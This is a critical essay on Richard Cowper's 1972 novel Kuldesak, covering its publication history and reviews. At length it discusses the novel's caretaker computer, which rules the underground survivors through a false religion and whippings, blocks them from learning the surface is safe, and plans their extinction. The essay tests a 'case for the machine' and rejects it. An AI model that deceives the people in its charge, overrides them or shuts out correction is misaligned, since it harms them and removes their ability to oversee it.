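# Richard Cowper's novel Kuldesak and its machine caretaker

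## The author, the book and its underground world

*Kuldesak* is a science fiction novel by the English writer Richard Cowper, which the London firm Victor Gollancz published in 1972. It is set on Earth, two thousand years after a holocaust drove humanity underground. People still live there on stacked floors, under the control of a caretaker computer. It gives orders through the Godvoice, which people take for the voice of God, and its Law forbids them to leave, but a young man named Mel finds a way to the surface. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Cowper, Richard* links the novel to the "pocket universe", a critics' term for an enclosed world whose inhabitants believe it is all of reality until someone gets out.

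### Richard Cowper

Richard Cowper was the pen name that John Middleton Murry Jr. (1926–2002) used for his science fiction. His father, of the same name, was a famous critic. The son published four novels as Colin Murry, after a childhood nickname, starting with *The Golden Valley* in 1958. They did only moderately well. After some years as a teacher, he turned to science fiction with *Breakthrough* (1967), a romantic story about extrasensory perception and a kind of backwards reincarnation. *Phoenix* and *Domino* followed from the same publisher, Dennis Dobson. *Kuldesak* (1972) was his fourth novel as Cowper and his first with Gollancz, which went on to publish most of the others. The last Colin Murry novel, *Private View*, came out the same year.

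Readers know Cowper mainly for his later books. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction describes *The Twilight of Briareus* (1974) as generally considered the best of his stand-alone novels. In it, a supernova upsets the world's weather, leaves England under snow and brings strange psychic influences. The Corlay books (1978–1982) are better known, and are set about a thousand years after the sea drowned much of low-lying England. An oppressive theocracy faces a new religion, which later becomes a repressive church itself. In *Richard Cowper (John Middleton Murry)*, a pair of obituaries for his friend, the novelist Christopher Priest picks out *Briareus* and the Corlay sequence as the best of Cowper's science fiction. Cowper's work was shortlisted for the Hugo, Nebula, British Fantasy and Locus awards, according to the publisher's biography on Hachette New Zealand's *Kuldesak* page.

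*Kuldesak* is a little untypical beside those books. Cowper usually wrote about southern England in the near future, on the brink of some great change, and about how much the mind can perceive. Here he used older elements of the genre: the bunker, the all-powerful computer and the boy who gets out. He still included a religion that supports a ruling power, as in the Corlay books. He also kept a kind of shared perception between minds, in this case between a young man and a small animal.

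### Publication, and the story about *The Twilight of Briareus*

The British Science Fiction Association's journal, Vector (1972), listed *Kuldesak* at £1.80 in its June issue among the books it had received from Gollancz, along with Ursula Le Guin's *The Tombs of Atuan*. Author Wars' *Kuldesak* page, part of an online bibliography, records a hardcover of 186 pages at the same price. Author Wars dates the printing of Doubleday's American edition to August 1972, from a code in the inner margin of the last page, and Kirkus Reviews (1972) gave its release date as 6 October.

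Quartet Books published a British paperback in 1973 at 40p, according to Author Wars, which takes the date from the book itself. Author Wars notes that the copyright page of Quartet's later reprint dates the first Quartet edition to 1975 and the reprint to 1976. The 1973 date is more reliable because it is printed in the earlier paperback. Author Wars also lists a 1976 Dutch translation by Winston Beck, which Born published under the English title. An ebook went on sale on 29 September 2011, according to the *Kuldesak* page of its publisher, SF Gateway.

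Two wrong publication dates for the novel are in circulation. The reader-review site Goodreads gives 1 December 1973 as the date of first publication, eighteen months after *Vector* had a copy, possibly because of the Quartet paperback published that year. Some accounts of how Cowper came to write *The Twilight of Briareus* date the novel to 1970.

That second error matters because of an anecdote about *Kuldesak*. John Champneys, a reader on Goodreads, remembers hearing that Cowper wrote the novel as a riposte to publishers who had turned down *Briareus*, a far better book, and that they then rejected *Kuldesak* too and eagerly accepted *Briareus*. Champneys finds the story odd and doesn't know where it came from. At least part of it is wrong, because Gollancz published *Kuldesak* well before *Briareus* appeared.

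Cowper gave a different account when Jeffrey Elliot interviewed him for the magazine *Fantasy Newsletter*, in the issue that Author Wars lists as number 36, May 1981. According to later summaries of the interview, Cowper said that he wrote *Briareus* almost immediately after the successful publication of *Kuldesak*, and thought it the more substantial book in every way. His publishers rejected it. He was discouraged, but he began another novel, *Clone*, to make fun of the science fiction people who had not liked *Briareus*. The publishers took *Clone*, it sold well, and they then took *Briareus*, which sold even better. The riposte was therefore *Clone*, a comedy about four clone brothers in the year 2072. Gollancz published *Clone* and *Kuldesak* at about the same time, so a reader could easily have misremembered which novel the story was about.

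Priest's *A Meeting with Richard Cowper* gives some outside support for the rejection. Priest recalls that Gollancz asked for his opinion of the *Briareus* manuscript in the summer of 1971, and that he recommended it warmly. When he met Cowper at a writers' workshop in September 1972, he learned that Gollancz had turned the book down flat. Cowper said the publisher had sent him a reader's report citing a "golden rule" of science fiction, that a story must not contain two unbelievable things. *Briareus* has a climatic disaster and an alien influence. Priest had never heard of the rule, and offered John Wyndham's *The Day of the Triffids*, which has both mass blindness and walking plants, as an obvious exception.

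After Priest's memoir first appeared, Malcolm Edwards, who then ran the Gollancz science fiction list, checked the firm's files and found that events could not have happened in quite the order Priest described. Priest concluded that he had run two conversations together. The memoir is therefore decent evidence that Cowper believed a reader's report had sunk *Briareus*, but it is poor evidence of when this happened.

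The summaries of Cowper's interview are also flawed, because they put the publication of *Kuldesak* in 1970. If 1970 is when he finished or sold the book, the rest of his sequence is consistent: he wrote *Kuldesak*, wrote *Briareus* and had it refused, wrote *Clone* and had it accepted, and finally had *Briareus* accepted. But that is a guess at what he meant. The order of publication is much more certain. *Kuldesak* was out by the autumn of 1972 at the latest. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction dates *Clone* to 1972 too, though other lists have 1973. *Briareus* came last, in early 1974, a date that Author Wars' *The Twilight of Briareus* takes from the trade magazine *Locus*. Cowper's own account rules out the Goodreads version, and it should carry more weight than half-remembered gossip. Publication order alone would not rule that version out, because a rejected manuscript can be older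 than a book published before it.

### Life in the Levels

The title is a phonetic spelling of "cul-de-sac", a dead end. Kirkus Reviews applied it to the whole human race, which has got itself into a place it cannot get out of. It also fits the setting literally, since the characters live in tunnels whose upper end the Law has closed to them. The spelling probably also reflects changes in the characters' language. Goodreads user SciFiOne points out that two thousand years is long enough for a language to change, and that Cowper builds some of that change into his prose. Words have changed in meaning, and some have almost no meaning that a modern reader could recover.

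Cowper's underground world is hard to understand at first. The book opens without a human point of view, and an alien observer frames the story. It also uses many capitalised nouns, and several readers say they were well into the book before they knew what these referred to. The summary below covers only what a newcomer needs.

People live on the Levels, the stacked floors of the underground world. One reader pictured whole cities moved below ground, or a single immense fallout shelter. The settlement is shrinking. Its people call the areas around the inhabited Levels the Deads. The Lost Levels are further off, and the Law forbids anyone to enter or pass them.

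Most of the main characters are Roamers, who travel the tunnels in small bands outside the settled order and occasionally sneak in to scavenge raw materials. Mel's band is one of these. The settled people are called Plants, a misleading name that Kirkus Reviews joked about, because they are human beings. Unlike Roamers, Plants have small buds on their temples, and the Godvoice controls them. The two groups meet only occasionally.

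The Roamers live apart but are still subject to the Law. Robots called Factors enforce it, keeping the Plants to their curfew and pursuing the Roamers through the tunnels. Champneys, on Goodreads, describes the Factors as following their programmed orders without seeing or feeling what they do. Roamers have more room to move than Plants and more chance to wonder about things, but they are also fugitives of sorts.

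The Partners are small animals that scout for the Roamers and can get into places too small for a person. Cowper never seems to specify their species. Mel's Partner is called Coney, an old word for a rabbit, but one reader pictures something like a chinchilla, and another, remembering eyes that light up green, wonders about cats. Champneys describes how Coney reports back. When it returns from a trip and settles in Mel's arms, he gives the command "Tell!" Coney creeps up to his face and presses its wet nose against his closed eyes. The two then become one, with Coney reliving the trip and Mel experiencing it at first hand.

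Mel gets more from Coney than he could from a messenger, because he receives the experience itself, including details the animal saw no point in. But it comes without explanation, so Mel, who has spent his whole life indoors, has to make sense of what Coney saw with the ideas he already has.

### Mel's way up

Mel is almost an adult when the story begins, and SF Gateway describes him as "questioning". Even asking what lies in the Lost Levels above is dangerous and close to disobedience, because the ban on them is absolute and, as far as anyone below knows, comes from God.

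A character called Barney has already died because he entered a Forbidden Level. The publisher's description gives his last cry as "I am a man! Everything is for Man!" His claim that no part of the world should be closed to human beings is central to the book's challenge to the Law. SF Gateway presents Mel's undertaking as an attempt to prove Barney right. Cowper uses flashback, so readers of the novel may not learn of these events in the order they happened.

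Coney, the Partner, finds the way out on a scouting trip, when he climbs through a gap and puts his head out above the ground. He goes back down and Tells, and Mel receives pictures that mean nothing to him. The place has no roof, and Mel has no memory of a sky. The Goodreads reviewer Metaphorosis says that it appears to be a whole new region, which is presumably how it would look to someone who had only ever known regions with ceilings.

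It is a neat way to begin an escape story. Mel rebels because he has seen something that doesn't fit the world as he understands it, through a witness with no reason to deceive him. He hasn't heard of a better world outside, and no wise old man has explained the lie to him. He can only find out what the pictures mean by going to look, which the Law forbids and which could get him killed.

According to SF Gateway, he leaves with three companions, and Champneys names Frankie, Jo and Bitos alongside him. Peter Coomber, who read the book in his early teens and again about fifty years later, remembers two Factors, the machine's robots, trying to stop the Roamers from leaving the Levels. He recognises the scene, along with some sycamore leaves, on one of the paperback covers. The party also has a fifth member "not of this earth", evidently the alien observer from the frame of the story.

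They come up to a surface deserted except for robots, which have kept working there for centuries. The robots silently harvest grain that no one eats. The land can grow crops again, but everyone who might eat them lives underground, under orders to stay there.

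## How the machine rules, and whether its care is benevolent

### The means of control

The machine rules largely through religion. On Goodreads, Champneys describes a meaningless Creed that people learn by rote, and another reader, Aaron, calls the society highly indoctrinated. According to a blurb for the 1972 American edition, quoted by the bookseller Porcupine Books, Mel keeps asking why nobody may go to the upper Levels, what "Outside" is, how Roamers differ from Plants, and why there are fewer and fewer people, and is always told "Godswill".

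That answer is hard to argue with because it contains nothing to check. If people had learned that the air above was poisonous, someone would eventually have asked whether it still was. People don't expect God's will to change, and anyone who keeps asking about it looks like a doubter.

The Law also bans the Lost Levels and anything beyond them. The ban covers the surface without naming it, so people can obey the Law all their lives without learning that the surface exists.

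The Godvoice gives the machine a more direct hold on the Plants, though reviewers don't explain how it works. SciFiOne, on Goodreads, wonders what "a planted person" might be. The name may refer to something planted in them, perhaps the buds on their temples, but that is a guess. The hold seems incomplete. Champneys mentions whippings for people who are in the wrong place at curfew, which would be unnecessary if the Godvoice could send everyone home. Frankie, one of Mel's companions, has also got free of it somehow, as bibliomaniac2021's review on the reading site StoryGraph describes Frankie as an ex-Plant.

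The godeyes watch the tunnels. They appear in the novel's opening pages, which BingeBooks reprints as a sample. Mel has woken in a dark cell after being flogged with an electric lash. A Partner called Seeker, who followed him there, shows him two Security Handlers loading his unconscious body onto a floater and guiding it down a tunnel. Mel wonders whether the godeyes saw Seeker, but the Eye for that stretch of tunnel had gone blind. The sensors around the cell aren't working either, and his sister Jo has been able to reach the door with food and a salve for his back.

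Mel's captors told him that the whipping was to remind him to behave. He hesitates over the salve because he has heard from Bitos that the Elds, apparently the elders of the community, count people's scars. If that is true, his scars serve as a kind of criminal record, even where the godeyes don't work. Champneys says there are worse punishments than whipping.

Reviewers disagree about which robots enforce the rules. Champneys and Metaphorosis, both on Goodreads, say the Factors do. bibliomaniac2021 says the Handlers do the guarding and whipping, and describes the Factors as simple machines with various jobs. The opening pages fit the second account better, since Security Handlers carry Mel away and the only Factor that appears is working in a field. But Peter Coomber remembers two Factors trying to stop the Roamers from leaving, which suggests that some Factors also do police work. "Factor"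 may just be the general word for a working robot.

All this force is for people who step out of line, and most people have little reason to. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Pocket Universe* entry, which names *Kuldesak*, separates stories of this kind from those whose characters know that they live inside a construct. In a true pocket universe, taboos keep people from learning that anything else exists. Prisoners who know there is an outside need walls and guards, but people who believe that the world is made of floors and ceilings have nowhere to escape to and will probably stay put even when no godeye can see them.

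The ignorance isn't total, though. Mel knows the word "Outside", even if nobody will tell him what it means. In the cell, trying to keep his mind off the pain, he thinks of "moon". Cowper puts the word in quotation marks, as though Mel had learned it but didn't yet know what it referred to.

Mel can get this far partly because he is a Roamer. The Godvoice has no such hold on Roamers, who also know the back ways. Jo reached the cell through the Deads, the abandoned areas, avoiding the main tunnels. The Partners also give them a source of information that the machine doesn't control. Seeker can squeeze through a vent and report what he has seen silently, so nobody can overhear. The machine can still hurt the Roamers it catches, as Mel's back shows.

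### What is on the surface

The novel's Earth, which the publisher calls ghostly and deserted, has no people but still has wildlife. The BingeBooks sample opens on an estuary at low tide, where Coney is keeping watch from a peephole above a spring. He notices a water mouse, a wild bee and the smell of moss, and below him four oyster-catchers are feeding at the edge of the water. With its green hills and clean evening light, the place could be a nature reserve.

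Two aliens, the Explorer and the Anthropologist, arrive in a silver bubble. They look like identical, very handsome young men, except that they have no nipples or sexual organs, and they talk by telepathy. They are amazed at how closely the place resembles their own world, even in the amount of salt in the water, which is about the same.

While they talk, a silver Farming Factor with arms like a spider's comes over a hill a mile away. It moves busily among neat rectangles of ripening cereal that nobody will eat, then disappears. Meanwhile Mel, in his cell, eats an unappetising paste called papple from a plastic tube, because it was all Jo could find.

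The robots are the best clue on the surface to how the system began. The Explorer estimates that what he has found is around two thousand years old. He reasons that the machines must at some point have become "self-perpetuating", perhaps gradually, over several generations. He also says that, unless they have definite evidence to the contrary, his people always assume "the connivance of the inventor race", meaning that the builders went along with what the machines became. He hasn't found any such evidence, but he has barely started, since he discovered only the day before that any humans had survived.

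SF Gateway is more definite, saying that people live under a "tyranny imposed upon them by their remote ancestors". If so, humans set up the confinement, and the machine didn't seize power from them. This fits the Explorer's account but is stronger evidence, because the publisher is summarising a finished book, whereas the Explorer is applying a rule of thumb. Neither account includes the ancestors' instructions to the machine, and much of the argument about its benevolence depends on them.

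They also don't say what the holocaust was. When the Anthropologist asks about a pandemic, the Explorer answers that there is no evidence of one, or that any evidence has been effectively destroyed. So the travellers come up into a healthy landscape with no sign of why anyone had to leave it.

### The machine's plan, and how it ends

Besides keeping people in, the machine has a "programme of eliminating the human race", according to bibliomaniac2021. A 2010 review on the book blog GrumBooks says that it is destroying humanity "for its own good". That could mean the computer's good, but the phrase nearly always refers to the good of whoever is being acted on, in which case the machine kills people as a kindness.

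Neither reviewer gives the machine's reasons. It may want to spare people a miserable decline or prevent a second holocaust, or it may be following an old instruction. The plan would also explain why humanity is shrinking, one of Mel's questions, although neither reviewer makes that connection.

Two characters are central to stopping the machine. One is the Anthropologist, the fifth member of Mel's party, who stays behind when the Explorer leaves, takes the name "Arfaxis" and speaks passable English. As a scholar from another planet, he has never been under the Law or been taught to say "Godswill". The other is Frankie, who, according to Metaphorosis, starts as a minor figure and suddenly becomes a key player. bibliomaniac2021 says Frankie has developed impressive psychokinetic powers (moving or changing things by thought). These are presumably the "new evolutionary trait" that GrumBooks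 mentions, in which case the threat to the machine comes from among the people it controlled most closely.

Accounts of the ending differ. In bibliomaniac2021's account, the aliens persuade the computer to stop its programme and let people come out onto the surface to thrive. In GrumBooks' account, the computer is outwitted through the new trait. Both could be true, since Frankie's powers might get the party as far as the machine and the aliens' arguments might then persuade it.

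If only one is right, the persuasion version has slightly better support. It is more detailed, while GrumBooks covers the ending in a few words in brackets. It also fits Derek's remark on Goodreads that the ending is a "near-literal deus ex machina" (a god from a machine), since in that version a false god changes its mind and sets everyone free. However, bibliomaniac2021 isn't always exact. bibliomaniac2021 describes both alien visitors pleading with the computer, but in the opening pages one of them, the Explorer, flies off and leaves the other to work alone, so it would have to return later in the book.

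### A case for the machine

Can anything be said for a computer that whips children and plans an extinction? Reviewers don't report any speech in its own defence. But leaving the extermination plan aside for a moment, one can build a reasonable case for its custodianship, meaning its practice of keeping people in its charge for their protection whether or not they agree:

1. The surface was once deadly.
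2. People gave the machine the job of keeping them alive.
3. It has done that job for two thousand years.
4. Therefore it should carry on.

The claim about the surface is probably true, since a whole species wouldn't move into tunnels without a strong reason. Keeping the doors shut may well have saved everyone's life at first.

It is less certain whether the machine was told to keep people alive or to keep them below. If it was told to keep them alive, it ought to open the doors as soon as the surface is safe, because living in a shrinking settlement is also dangerous. An order to keep them below would give it no reason to open the doors at all. Frightened survivors could easily have given that order when they meant the first, since both required staying underground at the time. The publisher's word "tyranny" suggests that they ordered confinement, but this is weak evidence because it comes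 from the book's jacket.

Keeping people alive for two thousand years is an achievement. Few human institutions have lasted nearly as long, and without the machine there might have been nobody left for Mel to free. But survival is a low standard, and the machine is now failing to meet even that. The settlement is shrinking and its population is falling. If the reviewers are right about the plan, the machine is causing this decline deliberately to eliminate the species, so it can't be defended as the species' preserver.

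Even if all three claims were true, the conclusion would also depend on the surface still being deadly, which it isn't. The wheat growing there proves little, since crops might do well in places that would make a person ill, but mice and birds also live on that estuary, and Coney has been up there and come back healthy. The machine could have learned this at any time by sending up a small animal. If the Farming Factors belong to the same system, as their name suggests, it has also had robots standing in those fields for centuries. It must therefore have either never checked the surface or ignored what it found.

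The secrecy has its own defence. In the early centuries, people who knew about the surface might have rushed back to it too soon, and one impatient group might have let the poison in for everybody. A commandment from God lasts longer than a safety rule, which people are tempted to test.

But a commandment also outlasts the danger, and this seems to me a bigger fault than the whipping. By forbidding people to ask whether the danger remains, the machine gets rid of everyone who could tell it that the danger has passed. Barney died for going to look, and Mel woke up in a cell after doing the same.

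### Guardian, tyrant or servant

The evidence supports three different views of the machine, and each has trouble with some of it.

Read most charitably, the machine is a guardian that has fed and sheltered people since the holocaust. GrumBooks' phrase "for its own good" gives it a caring motive even at its worst. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction compares the taboos of a pocket universe to the restrictions that parents place on children, and Mel's captors do talk like parents when they tell him to behave himself. Even Kirkus Reviews found some of the book's machines "endearing", though it didn't say which. But unlike parents, who expect their children to grow up and leave, the machine hasn't let anyone out in some eighty generations, and its care would end with killing them all.

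The machine is easier to call a tyrant than a benevolent ruler. It rules through fear and a false religion, uses the lash on a boy who went exploring, and wants its subjects dead, so they could fairly use the word. But tyrants usually want something, such as wealth or glory, and no reviewer mentions anything the machine gains from ruling. It doesn't even use the grain. SF Gateway refers to tyranny but blames the ancestors for it.

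The remaining possibility is that the machine is still faithfully carrying out orders that no longer have a purpose. The harvest is the best evidence for this. Someone once needed the grain and told the robots to bring it in, and nobody ever told them to stop. Champneys' picture of unseeing, unfeeling Factors also fits, as does the Explorer's theory that the machines gradually learned to keep themselves going. On this view, the Law was also sensible at first but stayed in force for too long.

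This view explains daily life on the Levels better than the other two do, but it doesn't easily explain the ending. Age alone doesn't turn an order to protect people into a plan to eliminate them, so either the ancestors gave a much stranger order than anyone reports, or the machine devised the plan itself. If bibliomaniac2021 is right that argument changes the machine's mind, then it could weigh reasons, was never simply bound by its instructions, and could have stopped earlier.

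Whether the machine's care is benevolent depends largely on which account of the ending is correct. If Frankie's powers outwit the machine, it may have been a mindless servant until the end. If the alien persuades it, the machine most likely meant well and had some freedom to judge, yet spent two thousand years punishing the only people who might have corrected it. Such good intentions don't amount to benevolence, at least not for the people subjected to them. The Factors might be excused for not knowing any better, but the computer that directs them would have less of an excuse.

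### Whom the system was for

Barney's last words, "I am a man! Everything is for Man!", sound defiant, but they are also a claim about what the system is for. Human beings built the machines, presumably for their own benefit. The Levels were meant to shelter people, and the grain to feed them. A system that Barney's own ancestors set up kills him for walking where he liked in a place they made.

The machine could agree with Barney that everything is for Man, with a capital letter, and still argue that the survival of the species comes first and might justify the death of one disobedient man. Barney's first sentence counters that argument. He says that he is a man, and he takes this to be enough to give him a share in everything, without claiming that he belongs to Man or is useful to Man. The machine's plan to eliminate humanity also undermines its appeal to the survival of the species, because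 a species can't benefit from its own extinction.

A third candidate for the "Man" whom the system serves is the dead. The Law makes everyone alive follow the wishes, or supposed wishes, of people who lived two thousand years before Mel. Those ancestors were human too, so in a sense the machine has been serving Man all along, though without ever consulting the living.

Barney's slogan, "Everything is for Man", has a less attractive side. It would be alarming to hear on that estuary, where the oyster-catchers have managed well without people, and it might be close to the attitude that brought on the holocaust, if human beings caused it. But Barney was a man in a tunnel who had never seen a bird on a beach, and by "everything" he meant the next floor up.

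## What reviewers made of the book

### Reception in 1972

*Kuldesak* seems to have had little attention when it came out. Kirkus Reviews gave it two sentences in its issue of 1 October 1972, a few days before the American edition went on sale. It called the plot a standard one about adventurous youths escaping a repressive society, but thought the characters and "a well-handled mystery" lifted the book out of the ordinary. Most later reviewers agree that the story is familiar, but they are much less sure about the mystery.

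*Vector* was the obvious place for a British review of *Kuldesak*. Michael Cross's (2011) index of *Vector* shows that the September/October issue did not review the novel, though it did review *The Tombs of Atuan*, which the journal had listed beside *Kuldesak* in June. The November/December issue has no review of *Kuldesak* either, although Vic Hallett reviewed Cowper's *Clone* there. The omission probably doesn't mean much, since the two issues reviewed only nine books between them and two Cowper novels had arrived from the same publisher in quick succession.

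Cowper's best-known hostile critic was the novelist Martin Amis, who began reviewing science fiction for the *Observer* in 1972, at first under the name Henry Tilney. Matthew Davis quotes these reviews in an essay for Strange Horizons. In September 1973 Amis complained of Cowper's silly jokes, his mispunctuation and his "endless chuckling sexual repartee", and in June 1976 of a "desperate eagerness to charm". Davis doesn't connect either remark with *Kuldesak*, and other books fit the dates better, since *Time Out of Mind* appeared in 1973 and *The Custodians* in 1976. But the Quartet paperback of *Kuldesak* also came out in 1973, and Amis sometimes reviewed reprints, so the first remark could conceivably be about it.

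Another remark by Amis seems to fit *Kuldesak* better, though Davis again names no book. On 28 May 1972 Amis wrote that science fiction writers "always go to pieces when dealing with idealistic, freedom-hungry youngsters". Mel is certainly one of those, and *Vector* had its copy of the novel by June. Davis takes the remark as a general complaint about older writers trying to please the young, which many novels would have provoked.

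When Amis gave up the column in 1977, he recalled that Cowper used to respond to his reviews by writing to the paper and suggesting it make Amis its Antarctic correspondent.

### Later reviews and ratings

The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction mentions the novel in one sentence, as an example of Cowper's use of traditional themes. It doesn't judge the book, though the same entry calls *Clone* amusing and finds parts of *Time Out of Mind* mechanical. In September 2010, GrumBooks wrote that neither the premise nor the ending was original, but that the writing was so skilful that this hardly mattered. Derek, on Goodreads in November 2017, was harsher, and thought the ending arbitrary and the setting the best thing in the book. Metaphorosis, in a review posted on both Goodreads and Hardcover (2024), gave it 3.5 stars and counted it among the good books of an uneven novelist. Another reviewer, bibliomaniac2021,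 gave it 3.75.

By April 2026, 43 people had rated the novel on Goodreads:

| Stars | Ratings |
|---|---|
| 5 | 10 |
| 4 | 10 |
| 3 | 20 |
| 2 | 2 |
| 1 | 1 |

The book's average rating on Goodreads is 3.6 stars, from 43 readers. Even if they had been picked at random, the margin of error would be about 0.3 stars either way, enough to cover both a lukewarm reception and a fairly warm one. They are also far from a random sample. Someone who rates an obscure novel from 1972 has usually gone looking for it, often because they liked it when they were young, and readers who gave up on it in 1973 mostly haven't rated it there. Peter Coomber remembered it for fifty years. Another reader first read it in the 1970s, always wanted to reread it, and still loved it after finally finding a copy. SciFiOne gave it an A+ in 1983 and an A in 2024.

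The nine written reviews there are not all independent. The one Doodles McC posted in March 2026 consists mostly of sentences from two older reviews, by Derek and Metaphorosis. It also repeats Derek's reference to "Vectors", which is probably a slip for Factors.

### Does the book explain too little?

Readers complain most often that Cowper doesn't tell them what is going on. Aaron, on Goodreads, blames a lack of world-building: he spent most of the book not knowing what the godeyes, Plants or Handlers were, and never got a good sense of the Levels. Derek found the flashback completely unnecessary and couldn't tell whether the cover copy spoiled the story or was the only thing that got it started. Champneys also felt lost in the first chapter, among strange words for even stranger concepts, but he soon felt at home in the underground setting. He advises readers to feel the book rather than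 read it.

The book's defenders see its piecemeal explanations as deliberate and say the pleasure is in working things out. bibliomaniac2021 distinguishes authors who describe their invented world in order, usually early on, from those who scatter the description through the book for the reader to assemble. Cowper does the second in *Kuldesak*. GrumBooks admires the partial glimpses at the edge of the story, which fill some gaps and leave others open.

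Even the book's defenders disagree about how much Cowper eventually explains. SciFiOne promises that "All will be explained", GrumBooks says that Cowper "does not explain anything", and bibliomaniac2021 says that he never fully explains the Plants. A reader can enjoy being puzzled on page 10 and understanding on page 60, but one who finishes the book still wondering what a Plant is may reasonably feel that Cowper left something out.

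The confusion also arguably puts readers in a position similar to Mel's when he can't make sense of Coney's pictures of the surface. The parallel is inexact, because Mel has never seen the sky but has used the words that trouble readers, such as "Factor", all his life. Still, both have to interpret somebody else's ordinary world without a guide, and a glossary would have spared readers that experience.

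Some of the book's odd language rewards attention. Derek says that any book that calls penises "that Thing of Joy which is a Beauty for ever" will be a hard sell. The phrase scrambles Keats's line "A thing of beauty is a joy for ever", and Keats mattered a great deal to Cowper. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction notes that an image from Keats runs all through his *Breakthrough*. So this looks like a deliberate joke, in which a famous line has survived two thousand years underground with its words in the wrong order and its meaning lost. The joke is a good one, but readers who don't recognise the line will just find the phrase embarrassing.

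Amis would probably have sided with the complainers, since he wrote in July 1972 that science fiction was "a genre in which intelligibility is all", according to Strange Horizons. That standard is too strict, because it would rule out most of the pleasure that bibliomaniac2021 describes. But that pleasure doesn't answer Aaron's complaint about the Levels. Piecing together a strange vocabulary can be fun, but readers have less to work with when they can't picture where the characters are standing.

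### Frankie's powers

Three Goodreads reviewers think the ending is a cheat, or nearly one, mainly because of Frankie, the former Plant with psychokinetic powers. Metaphorosis complains that Frankie suddenly becomes important with little character development, so the solution to humanity's problems appears out of nowhere, as though Cowper had run out of time or interest. Champneys objects that Frankie's powers are so great that they leave the other characters with little to do. Derek thinks Cowper simply decided to wrap things up.

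Metaphorosis suggests fixing the book by adding at least fifty pages and perhaps making Frankie the viewpoint character from the start. Coomber, who likes the book, also finds it too short. More pages would give Frankie time to develop, but they wouldn't address Champneys' objection. A character who can do nearly anything is a problem in a long book too, possibly a bigger one, because the reader has more time to wonder why Frankie doesn't fix everything.

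The reviewer bibliomaniac2021 offers a partial reply, listing a telepathically gifted woman able to "change the order of things" among the usual elements of a Cowper novel. Regular readers may therefore have half expected someone like Frankie, but newcomers need this book to prepare them for her.

Frankie is also less typical of Cowper than this suggests. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction says that Cowper doesn't usually link telepathy with the superman, as American writers often did. His gifted characters tend to be receptive, and the encyclopedia compares their gift to Keats's "negative capability", a patient openness without preconceptions. Mel's link with Coney fits that description well, since he receives what the animal has seen, whereas Frankie's gift acts on the world directly. The book opens with Mel's kind of power but apparently relies on Frankie's at the end, which may be part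 of why readers feel that the solution doesn't follow from the rest of the story.

How serious the fault is depends on how the machine's plan fails. If persuasion stops it, Frankie is only part of the solution, which then depends more on the alien visitors.

### Does the story need the aliens?

The Metaphorosis reviewer calls the alien "not strictly necessary" and a bit of a distraction, and would have been just as happy to see the humans work everything out for themselves. SciFiOne lists the opening, which has no human point of view, among the things that may confuse readers, but adds that the story soon moves to the human characters.

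The reviewer bibliomaniac2021 considers the aliens necessary to the plot because they persuade the computer to relent. But Cowper could have given the same arguments to a human. Mel, who has been scarred, has better reasons than any visitor to want the machine to change its mind.

The aliens are more useful at the beginning, when they can look at an empty estuary and some busy robots and ask what happened. Nobody from the Levels could do this, because nobody there knows that the estuary exists. But the reader also learns in the first few pages that the surface is green and healthy, so Mel's climb can surprise Mel but not the reader. The remaining tension is dramatic irony, because the reader knows more than Mel does. The "well-handled mystery" that Kirkus liked must lie somewhere else, perhaps in how the world got this way.

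Relying on help from another planet also fits poorly with Barney's dying cry that everything is for man, even though the publisher's blurb on Open Library presents the story as "justifying" that cry. The Metaphorosis reviewer's preference for an all-human solution is closer to what Barney had in mind.

### How original is it?

GrumBooks and Kirkus are right that the premise was well worn by 1972. People were making similar complaints at the time. According to Cross, the issue of *Vector* that reviewed *Clone* also carried an essay by the writer Joanna Russ, "The Wearing Out of Genre Materials".

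Pocket-universe stories tend to follow a pattern. A disaster or long voyage shuts people in. Over generations they forget why, and custom or religion replaces the real reason. Then someone young breaks a taboo, escapes through a door or up a shaft, and discovers that their universe is only a small part of a much larger one. The story depends on this discovery, because it has to change at once the meaning of everything the hero knew.

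The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Underground* entry traces one branch of this tradition to the bomb shelters of Cold War fiction. In stories set long enough after the war, the shelter can become a pocket universe. The entry's examples are Daniel F. Galouye's *Dark Universe* (1961), *Kuldesak*, and Roger Eldridge's *The Shadow of the Gloom-World* (1977).

*Dark Universe* has much in common with Cowper's novel. Galouye's survivors live underground in complete darkness, find their way by sound, and worship a lost Light whose nature they have forgotten. A young man goes looking for it. Their religion developed without a machine to run it, however, and the reader knows only what the hero knows. *Kuldesak* reminded bibliomaniac2021 of Brian Aldiss's *Non-Stop* (1958), which tells a similar story about passengers who no longer know they are on a starship.

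The idea of keeping people underground with a lie about the surface wasn't new either, and in this respect Philip K. Dick's *The Penultimate Truth* (1964) is even closer to *Kuldesak*. In Dick's novel, millions of people labour in underground shelters because broadcasts tell them that a nuclear war is still raging above. The war ended years ago, and the people behind the broadcasts benefit from the deception, living in great parks on the surface. In *Kuldesak*, nobody lives on the surface to profit from the lie.

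Readers' other comparisons are looser. Derek is reminded of *Logan's Run*. The 1976 film, the famous version with the sealed city and controlling computer, came out four years after *Kuldesak*, but the novel it was based on dates from 1967. Aaron and bibliomaniac2021 both mention Harlan Ellison's "A Boy and His Dog" (1969), in which a boy with a telepathic dog goes down from a ruined surface into an underground town. Aaron found *Kuldesak* far more intriguing than Ellison's story. bibliomaniac2021 notes that *Kuldesak* also has a dog, though a mechanical one.

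The charge of unoriginality is therefore fair for the setting and the outline of the plot. It is less fair for the Partners, whose way of reporting shows Mel the outside world while he is still indoors. He doesn't yet understand what he is seeing and has to decide whether to believe it. In most such stories, the hero has to reach the outside world to see it.

### *Kuldesak* and "The Machine Stops"

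The oldest closely related work is E. M. Forster's short story "The Machine Stops", published in the *Oxford and Cambridge Review* in November 1909. Forster's people live underground, each alone in a small room, where a worldwide Machine supplies food, air, medicine and conversation at the press of a button. Vashti, who gives lectures from her room, is entirely content. Her son Kuno climbs to the surface through an old ventilation shaft without a permit. The Machine's repair apparatus drags him back down, and the authorities threaten him with "Homelessness", which means expulsion to the surface and, supposedly, death. Some years later the Machine begins to break down. People grumble about each fault and then get used to it, until the Machine stops and they die.

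Kuno and Mel are clearly the same sort of young man. Kuno learns from walking about on his own feet that "Man is the measure", meaning that people should judge distance by what their legs can cover and the world by what their bodies can know. Barney's similar saying, "Everything is for man", is a stronger claim because it makes man the owner as well as the measure. Forster's rooms are hexagonal, like the cells of a bee, and bibliomaniac2021 describes Cowper's computer as hexagonal too. This may be a smaller echo, but it could easily be a coincidence.

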